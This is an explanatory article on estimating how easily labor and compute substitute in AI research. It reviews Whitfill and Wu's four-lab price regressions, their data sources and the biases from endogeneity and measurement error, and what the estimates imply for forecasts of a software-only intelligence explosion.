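# Endogeneity and small samples in estimates of labor–compute substitution in AI research

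## What is being estimated, and the two ways to estimate it

AI companies improve their models partly by buying more chips and partly by research into algorithms and training methods that get more out of each chip. This research has two main inputs, labor and research compute. Labor is the work of the scientists and engineers who propose ideas, write code and interpret results. Research compute is the computing power used for their experiments, excluding final training runs and serving customers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ.

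People are interested in this number because AI systems may take over the labor. A company could then multiply its research workforce by running more copies of a program, while its stock of chips grew much more slowly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the arguments on both sides. More labor could make up for scarce compute, because researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, choose among them better and learn more from small ones. Sceptics reply that even well-thought-out ideas eventually need testing in compute-intensive experiments. The evidence so far is thin. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists one study on the question, Whitfill and Wu's, and describes its findings as inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are also co-authors of the 2026 paper.

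### The meaning of σ

σ is the percentage change in the compute-to-labor ratio when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute and research output is unchanged. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% and the price of compute stays the same. A lab producing the same research as before will use more compute relative to labor. If its ratio of compute to labor rises by 0.5%, σ is 0.5; if the ratio rises by 2%, σ is 2. *Econometric Estimation of the "Constant Elasticity of Substitution" Function in R* (Henningsen and Henningsen, 2011) gives an example of each extreme. Bicycle wheels and frames have a σ of zero, because extra wheels are useless without extra frames. Electricity from two different power plants has an infinite σ. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

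To get from σ to a forecast one needs a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. Nearly all work on this question uses the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is research compute, L is labor, and F is the amount of effective research they produce. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how important compute is relative to labor. Doubling both inputs doubles F. The formula is undefined at σ = 1 because it would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it converges to the simpler Cobb–Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

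We can see what σ does by giving compute and labor equal weight, setting both to 1 so that research effort is also 1, and then increasing labor while holding compute fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labor captures most of the gain that any increase in labor could bring. This is because the exponent ρ is negative whenever σ is below 1. A large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the labor term approaches zero as labor grows, leaving only the compute term. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the labor term grows without bound.

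The ceiling rises steeply with σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tabulates the maximum speed-up for equal weights. Converted to σ, its figures are 4-fold at 0.67, 32-fold at 0.83 and 1,024-fold at 0.91. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If both inputs are measured relative to their present levels, γ is compute's share of present research spending. This is because, in a lab that minimizes its costs, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%, as Cunningham and colleagues derive. At σ = 0.5, adding labor could at most quadruple the research effort of a lab that spends a quarter of its research budget on compute, but could raise it by at most a third if the lab spends three quarters on compute.

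### Why the threshold at 1 matters

Some forecasters expect a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI faster and faster with no additional hardware. Whitfill and Wu model when this can happen. They assume that the speed of algorithmic improvement is proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the current quality of algorithms. The exponent φ describes whether progress gets easier or harder as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Once AI can do all the labor, better algorithms mean more automated researchers, so L grows with A. If σ is above 1, F grows in proportion, and an explosion requires φ + λ > 1. If σ is below 1, F reaches a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 implausible because progress would then accelerate without limit even with a constant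 number of human researchers and no automation.

The main qualification, which Forethought emphasizes, is that better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments.

The modeled increase in research effort also changes gradually as σ crosses the threshold of 1. With equal weights and a thousand times the labor, the CES function gives a 17-fold increase at σ = 0.9 and a 54-fold increase at σ = 1.1. Only the first case has a ceiling, and at 512-fold it is too high to matter much at first. An estimate slightly on the wrong side of 1 therefore has a limited effect on a forecast of the early stages, whereas confusing 0.5 with 2 would change it greatly. Forethought also cautions that economists have often estimated σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automation could change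 the ratio by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested whether σ stays constant over such a range.

Modellers borrow a value of σ because they lack a firm estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates for AI research run from σ = 0 to values above 1, which imply substitutes. The paper adopts 0.61 from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, with a range from 0 to 0.83. An explosion remains possible in Tadepalli's model even though σ is always below 1, because the share of research tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking, which raises the ceiling these tasks impose. Each halving of that share doubles the ceiling if σ is 0 and raises it almost sixfold if σ is 0.61. Learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of Tadepalli's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. This result does not cover compute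 for experiments, because the model includes only the compute that runs the automated researchers. The model also rules out substitutes by assumption.

### Estimating σ from prices

One way to estimate σ is to observe how labs change their mix of compute and labor when prices change. Whitfill and Wu, who applied this method to four AI labs, model a lab as first deciding how much research effort it wants and then choosing the cheapest mix of compute and labor that delivers it. The estimate uses only the second decision, so there is no need to explain why the lab wanted that much research.

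Let r be the price of a unit of compute and w the wage of a researcher, so that research costs rK + wL. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute must add as much research as the last dollar spent on labor. Otherwise the lab could move a dollar from one to the other and get more for its money. In symbols,

(∂F/∂K)/r = (∂F/∂L)/w

where ∂F/∂K is the marginal product of compute, the extra research from one more unit of it, and ∂F/∂L is the same for labor. For the CES function the marginal products are γ(F/K)^(1/σ) and (1 − γ)(F/L)^(1/σ). Putting these into the condition and rearranging makes F drop out:

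w/r = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (K/L)^(1/σ)

Now raise both sides to the power σ, solve for K/L and take logarithms:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + σ ln(w/r)

The first term on the right does not involve prices or quantities, which leaves the price-based equation:

ln(compute/labor) = constant + σ ln(wage/compute price)

If one plots the logarithm of the compute-to-labor ratio against the logarithm of the relative price of labor, the points should lie along a straight line with slope σ. Regression, the standard way to fit a line to scattered points, estimates σ. When researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, a lab raises its compute per researcher by 41% if σ = 0.5, doubles it if σ = 1, and quadruples it if σ = 2.

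This method does not require a measure of research output, which is very hard to obtain. General improvements in productivity don't affect the estimate either. A new software tool that makes compute and labor more useful in the same proportion multiplies both marginal products by the same factor, which cancels out of their ratio. A change that favors one input does not cancel. If a new technique makes compute more useful relative to labor, γ rises, and the lab buys more compute per researcher at the same prices. The derivation also assumes that labs minimize costs, take prices as given, and can adjust both inputs within the period of observation. *On Estimation of the CES Production Function* (Kmenta, 1967) explains that the regression gives a reliable estimate of σ if the market sets the prices and individual firms have no influence on them.

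The same relation has a second form, in terms of money. Compute spending divided by labor spending is rK/(wL). Subtracting ln(w/r) from both sides of the price-based equation gives

ln(compute spending/labor spending) = constant + (σ − 1) ln(wage/compute price)

In this form the slope is σ − 1, so the way a company's spending shares respond to prices shows whether σ is above or below 1. Suppose compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If compute and labor are complements (σ < 1), the lab buys more compute, but not enough to offset the lower price, so compute's share of spending falls. If they are substitutes (σ > 1), compute's share rises. If σ = 1, the shares stay constant however relative prices change.

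Economists have used this form on ordinary industries with far more data than AI research offers. Raval (2018), in *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, compared American manufacturing plants in high-wage and low-wage places, using censuses that typically cover more than 180,000 plants. Capital's share of costs was lower where wages were higher, as expected if capital and labor are complements, and the estimates of σ between them lay between 0.3 and 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect the same σ in AI research. The study is still a useful standard for method because Raval could compare thousands of plants that faced different wages in the same year, which is not possible with a handful of AI labs.

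### Estimating σ from research output

The other approach measures research output directly and asks how it varies with compute and labor. It needs no prices and no assumption that labs keep their costs down. The difficulty is that the CES function does not turn into a straight line when one takes logarithms. Kmenta proposed an approximation that ordinary regression can handle. It is a Taylor expansion, which replaces a complicated curve with a simple polynomial that matches it closely near a chosen point, here the point σ = 1:

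ln(output) ≈ constant + νγ ln K + ν(1 − γ) ln L − ½ν γ(1 − γ) × ((1 − σ)/σ) × (ln K − ln L)²

The new symbol ν stands for returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output when ν = 1. The terms in ln K and ln L alone make up the Cobb–Douglas function. The elasticity σ appears only in the last term, called the curvature term, which contains the squared logarithm of the compute-to-labor ratio. If σ is below 1, this term is negative, so an imbalance between compute and labor in either direction lowers output. The term is zero when σ = 1 and positive when σ is above 1.

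The estimate of σ therefore depends on small differences in output. Suppose the weights are equal, ν = 1, and units are chosen so that a balanced mix has a compute-to-researcher ratio of 1. A lab with a ratio of 2 would produce about 6% less than Cobb–Douglas predicts for the same inputs if σ is 0.5, and about 3% more if σ is 2. Distinguishing strong complements from strong substitutes at that ratio would require a measure of research output accurate to within a few percent. Large values of σ are even harder to tell apart, because the factor (1 − σ)/σ is −0.5 at σ = 2 and never goes below −1 however large σ becomes.

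Kmenta's example illustrates the resulting imprecision. Using American non-farm data for 1947 to 1960, and with the weight γ fixed in advance, the regression produced a σ of 0.67. Economists usually report an estimate with its standard error, which measures how far chance might have moved it. They treat values within about two standard errors as compatible with the data. For Kmenta's estimate, that range runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.6, which includes both complements and substitutes.

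More variation in the mix of inputs would make the curvature easier to see, but Kmenta's approximation gets worse as the mix moves away from balance. At σ = 0.5, it is within 0.3% of the true CES value while the ratio of labor to compute stays between one half and two. At a ratio of one tenth, it is 12% too low. A researcher can avoid this error by fitting the exact CES function with a computer search, but that method is somewhat less reliable. Henningsen and Henningsen tried both methods on 200 artificial observations, generated with a true σ of 0.67 and free of the problems found in real data. The approximation gave 0.54 and the exact function 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.12. They also report another researcher's simulations, in which estimates of σ from computer searches tended toward zero, one or infinity.

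Corbo (1976), in *Second-Order Approximations for Estimating Production Functions*, raised the more basic objection that a different production function, in which σ varies with the mix of inputs, has an approximation of exactly the same form. Finding curvature in the data is therefore no evidence that σ is constant, and converting the curvature into σ assumes that the CES function is right. Corbo also pointed out that the converted value depends on the units of measurement. Counting compute in arithmetic operations instead of chip-hours changes the estimated weight γ but not the coefficient on the squared term, so the σ calculated from the two also changes.

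Researchers can use prices and output together where data on both exist. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, found in simulations that fitting the production function and the cost-minimization conditions together works better than fitting either alone. Doing this for AI labs would require a usable measure of research output as well as data on wages and compute prices.

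### Why a fitted slope can mislead

Both methods fit a line or a curve to what labs happened to do, and a pattern in such data need not reflect cause and effect. For example, an ice-cream seller who plots sales against price to learn how price affects sales might find that sales are higher on days when the price is higher, because the seller raises prices on hot days, when people want ice cream anyway.

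Economists call this problem endogeneity. The explanatory variable, here the price, is correlated with unmeasured causes of the outcome, so its slope in the regression is not its causal effect. Temperature is an omitted variable because it affects sales and is correlated with the price, but the seller left it out of the regression. Whitfill and Wu describe a similar problem for AI labs. If researchers in general become more productive, their wages rise because labs compete for them, and each researcher can also make good use of more compute. Wages and compute per researcher then rise together, so the regression gives a high estimate of σ even if no lab has substituted one input for the other.

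A short formula gives the direction of the error. Write the price-based equation with an error term u, which collects everything apart from prices that moves the compute-to-labor ratio. With enough data, the fitted slope approaches

σ + cov(ln(w/r), u)/var(ln(w/r))

where cov, the covariance, is positive if two things tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls, and var, the variance, measures how much the relative price moves around. If the unmeasured causes push the ratio up at the times and places where labor is relatively expensive, the estimate is too high. If they push it down there, the estimate is too low. Collecting more observations of the same kind does not help, since the second term does not shrink as the sample grows. The output-based equation has its own version of the problem. It needs compute and labor to be unrelated to unmeasured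 causes of research success, and a lab with a promising idea will tend to hire people and buy compute to pursue it.

The ice-cream seller could get around the weather with an instrument, which is a variable that shifts the price and affects sales in no other way. The cost of milk might work. When milk gets more expensive, the seller raises prices, and customers who don't follow the milk market respond only to the price. Comparing sales when milk is expensive with sales when it is cheap therefore isolates the effect of price. We can check in the data whether milk costs move the price, but we can only argue that they affect sales in no other way. Raval needed something that moved local wages without changing how plants combine capital and labor. One of his instruments was how pleasant a place is to live in, on the reasoning that people accept lower pay to live somewhere nice. The estimates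 of σ hardly changed.

Fixed effects are a simpler remedy for part of the problem. At any given price, a kiosk on the beach sells more than a kiosk by the railway station, and a separate constant for each kiosk absorbs that permanent difference. The regression then compares each kiosk only with itself on other days. Hot days remain a problem because the weather changes from day to day. A constant for each day would absorb the effect of the weather, provided the weather is the same at every kiosk, but it would also absorb any price change the seller makes at every kiosk at once. Similarly, constants for each AI lab remove lasting differences between labs, and constants for each year remove whatever all labs share in that year, including any shared movement in prices.

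Even without endogeneity, the estimated slope can be wrong if the seller records prices inaccurately. Suppose the recorded prices contain classical measurement error, meaning random errors unrelated to the true price and to everything else that affects sales. Some days then look expensive or cheap when they were neither, and sales on those days show no corresponding change, so the fitted line is too flat. If the errors vary as much as the true prices do, the slope shrinks by half. Random errors in the sales figures add scatter but do not bias the slope.

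A flaw biases an estimate of σ toward complementarity if it pushes the estimate down, and toward substitution if it pushes the estimate up, whether or not the result crosses 1. In the price-based equation the slope is σ itself, so flattening makes the estimate too low. Other biases push the estimate toward 1 or away from it, so their direction depends on the true value. In the output-based equation, flattening shrinks the coefficient on the curvature term, where zero corresponds to σ = 1. Random error in the measured inputs therefore tends to make both complements and substitutes look closer to Cobb–Douglas. The spending form of the price equation can instead push the estimate away from 1. If the price series records only half of each true movement in ln(w/r) while the spending figures are right, the estimated slope is double its true value of σ − 1, so a true σ of 0.8 is estimated as 0.6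 and a true σ of 1.2 as 1.4.

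## The four-lab study of prices and input choices

Whitfill and Wu fitted the price-based equation to yearly data on four AI labs: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They described the work in a forum post and a paper in the summer of 2025. Until then, the main estimate in the debate about AI research came from data on manufacturing plants. Whitfill and Wu rated their confidence as medium. They warned that the data were patchy and relied on a good amount of guesswork, and that AI tools had written a fair amount of the code for the data work.

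The study estimated σ twice from the same data. With compute measured in the ordinary way, σ was 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. With compute measured by how many near-frontier experiments it allows, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is well within the margin of error of zero, which would make compute and labor perfect complements, like bicycle wheels and frames. In a CES function with equal weights and compute held fixed, a thousandfold increase in labor raises research effort about 330-fold if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is zero.

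### The data

The sample covers DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Labs publish few of the figures used in the regression, so Whitfill and Wu gathered them from several sources.

| Variable | Main source | How Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Headcounts from PitchBook, a database on private companies | They counted all staff, because PitchBook does not separate researchers from other employees |
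| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up over each lab's models in a year | If a lab released no major model, they repeated the previous year's figure |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | They applied OpenAI's reported spending ratio for 2024 to every lab and year |
| Wage | Staff costs divided by headcount, from the accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018) | They used job postings, salary websites and news reports |
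| Price of compute | Epoch AI's rental prices for GPUs, the chips that run AI models | They guessed which mix of chips each lab was using |

Where company accounts didn't report wages, they looked for the pay of research scientists at one standard grade, level III. They used salary, which they assumed was 40% of total compensation. For the price of compute, they matched each lab with its cloud provider, such as OpenAI with Microsoft Azure, and divided the rental price of a chip by the number of operations it can perform. If a new chip costs twice as much per hour but does four times as much work, the price of compute therefore halves. All prices are in 2023 dollars.

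Several of these shortcuts are harmless if the error is the same every year. If researchers always make up half of a lab's staff, counting everyone doubles the labor figure every year, which changes the constant in the logarithmic equation but not the slope. A fixed ratio of salary to total pay likewise affects only the constant. Errors that drift over time can change the slope. Whitfill and Wu considered research compute the coarsest of their variables. The one-third ratio comes from a single report by the news outlet The Information about one lab in one year.

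The main regressions have 27 observations, two more than the 25 lab-years listed above. The subsamples Whitfill and Wu used to check their results help identify the extra two. DeepMind on its own supplies 11 observations, as listed, so neither belongs to DeepMind. The sample from 2020 onward has 16 observations, while the list implies 15, so one dates from before 2020 and the other from 2020 or later. Dropping 2024 removes four observations, one per lab, so the later one dates from 2023 at the latest. OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 would fit, since the companies began in those years.

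### Two ways to count compute

The first specification is the price-based equation with lab fixed effects, so the estimate of σ comes from how each lab's compute per employee changed over time as the relative price changed.

Whitfill and Wu saw a possible problem with the first specification, in which the compute that a researcher needs does not depend on the size of the models the lab is building. A technique that works in a small model may fail in a very large one, so researchers may have to test it near full scale. As frontier models grow, each useful experiment would then require more compute.

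The second specification therefore replaces research compute K with the number of frontier experiments it allows:

E = x × K/T

T is the compute used to train frontier models. Whitfill and Wu measured it as each lab's own training compute for the year. The factor x, which is at least 1, accounts for what a lab can learn from smaller experiments. If research compute equals training compute and results from smaller experiments can't be extrapolated to frontier scale, x is 1 and the lab can run one frontier experiment. If tests at a thousandth of the frontier scale are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the lab can run a thousand of them.

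One frontier experiment costs rT/x, where r is again the price of a unit of compute. Putting E in place of K and rT/x in place of r in the price-based equation, and then solving for compute per researcher, gives

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

A fixed x becomes part of the constant, so estimating σ doesn't require knowing its value. The only new variable is ln T. If σ is zero, the price term drops out and compute per researcher grows in proportion to the frontier training run, regardless of prices. Better algorithms don't relieve the shortage in this specification, because Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithmic progress makes experiments and training runs more efficient at the same rate, which leaves K/T unchanged.

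### The estimates and the robustness checks

The table gives the main results and the checks. The standard errors, in parentheses, include Whitfill and Wu's own uncertainty about the data. To calculate these errors, they repeated the estimation many times, each time adding random noise to the variables according to how unsure they were of each.

| Sample or change | σ with total research compute | σ with frontier experiments | Observations |
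|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 2.58 (0.68) | −0.10 (0.30) | 27 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) | 16 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) | 23 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) | 11 |
| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) | 27 |

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research work before 2025. In one check they dropped 2024, because they thought the assumption was borderline for that year. In another they looked at DeepMind separately, because its wage data are the best. The last row treats algorithmic progress as a further fall in the price of compute, an idea from a discussion under the forum post, and assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. They also tried local wages as an instrument for the relative price, which changed neither main estimate much.

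With the price adjustment, the first specification gives an estimate of 0.89, which is below 1 and so indicates complements. The forum post nevertheless describes the results as qualitatively similar in every case, with substitutes in the first specification and complements in the second. A note in the paper's appendix also calls the adjusted estimates "qualitatively similar". The range of two standard errors around 0.89, about 0.65 to 1.14, includes both complements and substitutes, as do the corresponding ranges for the sample from 2020 onward and for DeepMind alone.

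In the second column, every range lies entirely below 1. But all the estimates are negative, and σ cannot be negative. Four are close enough to zero that chance could easily explain the sign, but the estimate for 2020 onward, −0.77, is more than one standard error below zero. The standard errors are also uncertain because there are only four labs.

### Why the two specifications disagree

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, but frontier training runs grew so fast that an experiment of a given size relative to the frontier became more expensive. Labs also spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. A commenter on the forum post used these facts to explain the two results, and Whitfill and Wu agreed. If the relevant input is compute itself, labs spent a larger share on it as it got cheaper, which means they were substituting it for labor. If the relevant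 input is frontier experiments, the share rose even though they became more expensive, which means labor was a poor substitute for them.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that over several years wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth of its initial level, a lab's staff grows tenfold and its training compute grows 4,000-fold. Under the one-third rule, research compute also grows 4,000-fold, so compute per employee rises 400-fold. In the first specification, labor becomes ten times as expensive relative to compute, so the 400-fold rise implies a σ of 2.6.

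The same purchases can also be counted in frontier experiments. Each experiment now needs 4,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 400 times as much as before. The lab can afford a third of a frontier experiment, as it could at the start, but has ten times as many employees. Frontier experiments per employee have therefore fallen tenfold in response to a 400-fold rise in their relative price, which implies a σ of about 0.4. Both calculations use the same 40-fold rise in compute spending relative to the wage bill and differ only in the price they attach to it.

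The commenter added that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018. The commenter therefore found the evidence for complements weaker than expected, because labs facing increasingly expensive frontier experiments should have kept raising compute per employee.

This comparison explains why the second estimate is below 1, but it is as low as −0.10 because of how Whitfill and Wu ran the regression. In the equation above, the coefficients on ln(w/r) and ln T are σ and 1 − σ, so they should add up to 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated both coefficients without imposing this constraint and took the first as their estimate of σ. The growth of training runs, which dominates the example, then provides no direct information about σ. The estimate depends entirely on movements in the relative price that do not coincide with movements in training compute.

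The one-third rule restricts it further. Since K is always T/3, the left-hand side of the regression is

ln(K/L) = ln T − ln 3 − ln L

The regression already includes ln T on the right-hand side, so relative prices can explain only the remaining variation in headcount. The estimated σ is the percentage by which headcount falls when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, with training compute held fixed. An estimate of −0.10 means that headcount was 0.1% higher. Whitfill and Wu's data thus show almost no tendency for labs to employ fewer people when labor was relatively expensive. The data don't separately measure whether labs ran more or fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that they in effect assume a constant number of frontier experiments, and that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

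The overlap between the two sides of the equation also produces a very close fit. In the DeepMind sample, the second specification accounts for 99.5% of the variation in compute per employee, compared with 82% for the first. The closer fit is not evidence for the second specification, because a variable that is part of the outcome will always help to predict it.

### Why the authors leaned toward complements

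Whitfill and Wu wrote in the forum post that they would choose the frontier-experiments version if they had to pick one. The first specification is the special case in which training compute has no effect of its own. They reasoned that if this specification were correct, adding ln T to the regression should not change the slope on the relative price, but the slope fell from 2.58 to −0.10. They concluded that compute "could majorly bottleneck the intelligence explosion", though they said they had not changed their minds by a huge amount.

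They also called this reasoning "far from airtight". If both specifications are wrong, adding a variable can make the estimate worse. For example, the added variable may absorb real effects of the price while leaving other sources of bias in place.

The way Whitfill and Wu constructed research compute weakens the argument further. Suppose the first specification is right except for some random scatter. A lab with unusually high research compute for its staff and prices will then also have unusually high recorded training compute, because they calculated one figure from the other. The regression will therefore attribute part of the scatter to training compute. Since training compute and the relative price of labor rose together, the slope on the price will fall somewhat even though the first specification is right. The paper does not choose between the two specifications. It concludes that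 the prospects for a software-only intelligence explosion depend heavily on whether researchers need frontier-scale experiments or can extrapolate from smaller ones.

Another commenter doubted both estimates because the labs did not seem to be minimizing costs. The commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. On those figures, labor contributes about 2.5 times as much as compute at the margin, so a lab minimizing its costs would spend about 2.5 times as much on labor as on compute. The commenter put the actual ratio of wages to research compute spending at 0.28, about a ninth of that. Whitfill and Wu replied that the best figures they had, for OpenAI in 2024, were $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Those figures give a ratio of 0.7, which would shrink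 the gap to a factor of about 3.6.

The guesses about output may be wrong, and the two ratios may refer to different labs. But if a gap this large is real, the condition the regression uses to derive σ does not hold. The commenter thought a broken assumption was more likely than a σ as extreme as −0.10 or 2.58. Whitfill and Wu accepted that their model of the lab's choice might be wrong. For instance, rapid hiring may impose costs beyond wages, and large chip buyers may get discounts.

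### How researchers read the estimate now

Researchers were still relying on this study in the autumn of 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite it as their source for whether compute could hold back an explosion driven by software alone, and they call the evidence mixed. They think the limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but that nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research could improve these methods. Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, likewise cites the study only for the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to labor.

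Whitfill and Wu are more cautious in a later paper on recursive self-improvement, written with seven other economists, than in their forum post. The paper was out by July 2026, when METR (2026), a research organization that assesses the risks of frontier AI and now employs Whitfill, published a note about it. In the September version, Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 findings inconclusive because of the quality of the data and because it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute increases with training compute, the point on which the two specifications differ.

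The economists also stopped relying on a CES function for AI research. They write that it is "not obvious what this function looks like", because researchers poorly understand both the returns to intelligence and the differences between human and AI workers. To test whether AI progress is accelerating by itself, they instead use the percentage by which research effort currently rises when AI systems become more capable. In principle, one can measure this percentage without knowing σ, but Cunningham and colleagues note that σ still determines how fast it falls as experimental compute becomes the bottleneck.

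## Errors in the measured inputs and prices

The poor data in the four-lab study widen the margin of error and also bias the estimate of σ. The direction of the bias from each flaw depends on where the error enters the price-based equation and on whether it grows over time. The same flaw can affect the total-compute estimate (2.58) and the frontier-experiments estimate (−0.10) quite differently.

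### Random errors in the relative price

Random errors in recorded wages or compute prices flatten the fitted line, as they do for an ice-cream seller who keeps inaccurate price records. Write V for the variance of the true relative price, in logarithms, and N for the variance of the errors. With enough data, the fitted slope approaches

σ × V/(V + N)

Errors in the recorded price always bias the estimate of σ toward complementarity. If they make up a tenth of the variation in that price, a true σ of 2 is estimated as 1.8 and a true σ of 0.5 as 0.45.

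Whitfill and Wu considered DeepMind's wage data their best, but even these data include changes that have little to do with the cost of hiring a researcher. The Decoder reported that DeepMind's staff costs fell by 39% in 2022, from nearly $1.2 billion to nearly $731 million. Unless headcount fell just as sharply, dividing staff costs by headcount gives a large drop in the wage. The cost of hiring a researcher is unlikely to have fallen that much within a year.

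Some of these swings may come from arrangements within Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), other Alphabet companies employ the workforce. Administrative expenses rose from £1,010 million to £1,391 million in 2023, mainly because of staff costs. They fell to £1,114 million in 2024 because of lower charges from the rest of the group, according to that year's report. For 2016, Business Insider quotes the item as "staff costs and other related costs", so it may have covered more than pay.

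We can limit how much flattening has occurred by running the regression in reverse, with the relative price as the outcome and the compute-to-labor ratio as the explanatory variable. Random errors in the price are now harmless scatter in the outcome, and it is the scatter in the compute-to-labor ratio that flattens the line. Turning this flattened line back around, by taking one divided by its slope, gives an estimate of σ that is too steep. If U is the variance of everything apart from prices that moves the compute-to-labor ratio, the two estimates approach

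ordinary regression: σ × V/(V + N)

reverse regression: σ + U/(σV)

The true σ is at least as large as the ordinary estimate and at most as large as the reverse estimate. Dividing the ordinary estimate by the reverse one gives R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression accounts for, so the upper limit is the ordinary estimate divided by R².

For DeepMind alone, the total-compute slope is 2.297 and R² is 0.820, which gives a range from 2.30 to 2.80. The R² for all four labs is unsuitable here because it includes differences between labs that the lab constants absorb. Correcting for random price errors would raise σ by at most 0.5, moving it further from the frontier-experiments estimate. The range allows for these errors but not for sampling error or endogeneity. Sampling error matters more than random price errors because, with only 11 observations, the standard error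 is 0.81.

The frontier-experiments estimate is much more vulnerable to random price errors, because it uses only the price movements that do not coincide with changes in training compute. The published coefficients imply that training compute accounts for about 82% of the variation in DeepMind's recorded relative price, leaving 18%. Random errors amounting to 5% of the total variation would make up more than a quarter of this remainder and shrink the estimate of σ by the same proportion. If errors made up 18% of the total, the most the reverse regression allows when the total-compute equation is right, they would account for the whole remainder, and the estimate would be zero whatever the true σ. Random price errors could therefore explain why the frontier-experiments estimate is close to zero, though not why the total-compute estimate is so high.

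Whitfill and Wu's use of local wages as an instrument is a partial check. Random errors in a lab's recorded wages should be unrelated to local wages, so the instrument should remove the flattening. With it, the total-compute estimate rose from 2.58 to 2.77 and the frontier-experiments estimate from −0.10 to 0.13. Both moved in the expected direction, but by less than their standard errors of 0.31 and 0.38. Whitfill and Wu also ran simulations that added noise to their variables, which doubled the standard error of the total-compute estimate from 0.34 to 0.68. These simulations do not correct the bias, because they add new noise to figures that are already noisy.

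### Headcount on both sides of the equation

Where Whitfill and Wu took wages from company accounts, they divided staff costs by headcount, which is also the denominator of compute per employee. If the recorded headcount is 10% too high, both the wage and compute per employee will be about 9% too low. With this problem, which economists call division bias, both sides of the equation move by the same percentage, as they would if σ were exactly 1.

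To derive its size, let v be the random error in the logarithm of headcount and M its variance. The recorded relative price is the true one minus v, and the recorded compute-to-labor ratio is also the true one minus v. The covariance between them is therefore σV + M, and the variance of the recorded price is V + M. The slope approaches

(σV + M)/(V + M) = σ × V/(V + M) + 1 × M/(V + M)

The estimate is a weighted average of the true σ and 1. If headcount errors make up a tenth of the variation in the recorded price, a true σ of 3 is estimated as 2.8 and a true σ of 0 as 0.1. Division bias thus moves estimates toward 1, understating how strongly labor and compute substitute for or complement each other.

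When the data contain both headcount errors and other random price errors, the estimated slope is a weighted average of σ, 1 and 0. The weights are the shares of recorded price variation that come from true price movements, headcount errors and other errors, respectively. If compute and labor are complements (σ below 1), this average cannot exceed 1, so something other than random error must have produced the estimate of 2.58. The upper limit of 2.80 is less secure because the reverse regression assumes that the errors on the two sides are unrelated, and headcount errors affect both sides. For example, if the true σ is 3, headcount errors account for a tenth of the variation and there is no other scatter, the reverse regression gives 2.93, which is below the true value.

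In the frontier-experiments regression, headcount errors push an estimate near zero upward. At DeepMind, errors amounting to 5% of the total price variation would turn a true σ of zero into an estimate of almost 0.3. The actual estimate was −0.01, so either the headcount errors were smaller or another bias offset them.

DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, another Alphabet research group, in April 2023 could have caused an error of this type. DeepMind's directors state that the merger had no impact on the company's operations that year, and the accounts cover only the original company. If a database counts everyone at the merged lab, the calculation divides the original company's staff costs by the combined headcount of both groups.

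For the other lab-years, the recorded wage does not depend on headcount, so headcount errors affect only compute per employee. Random errors in it just add scatter, but errors that build up over time bias the estimate of σ. For OpenAI after 2023, press reports give about half the headcount that market research firms do. If the recorded headcount is too high in the latest years, measured compute per employee grows too slowly and the estimate of σ is too low.

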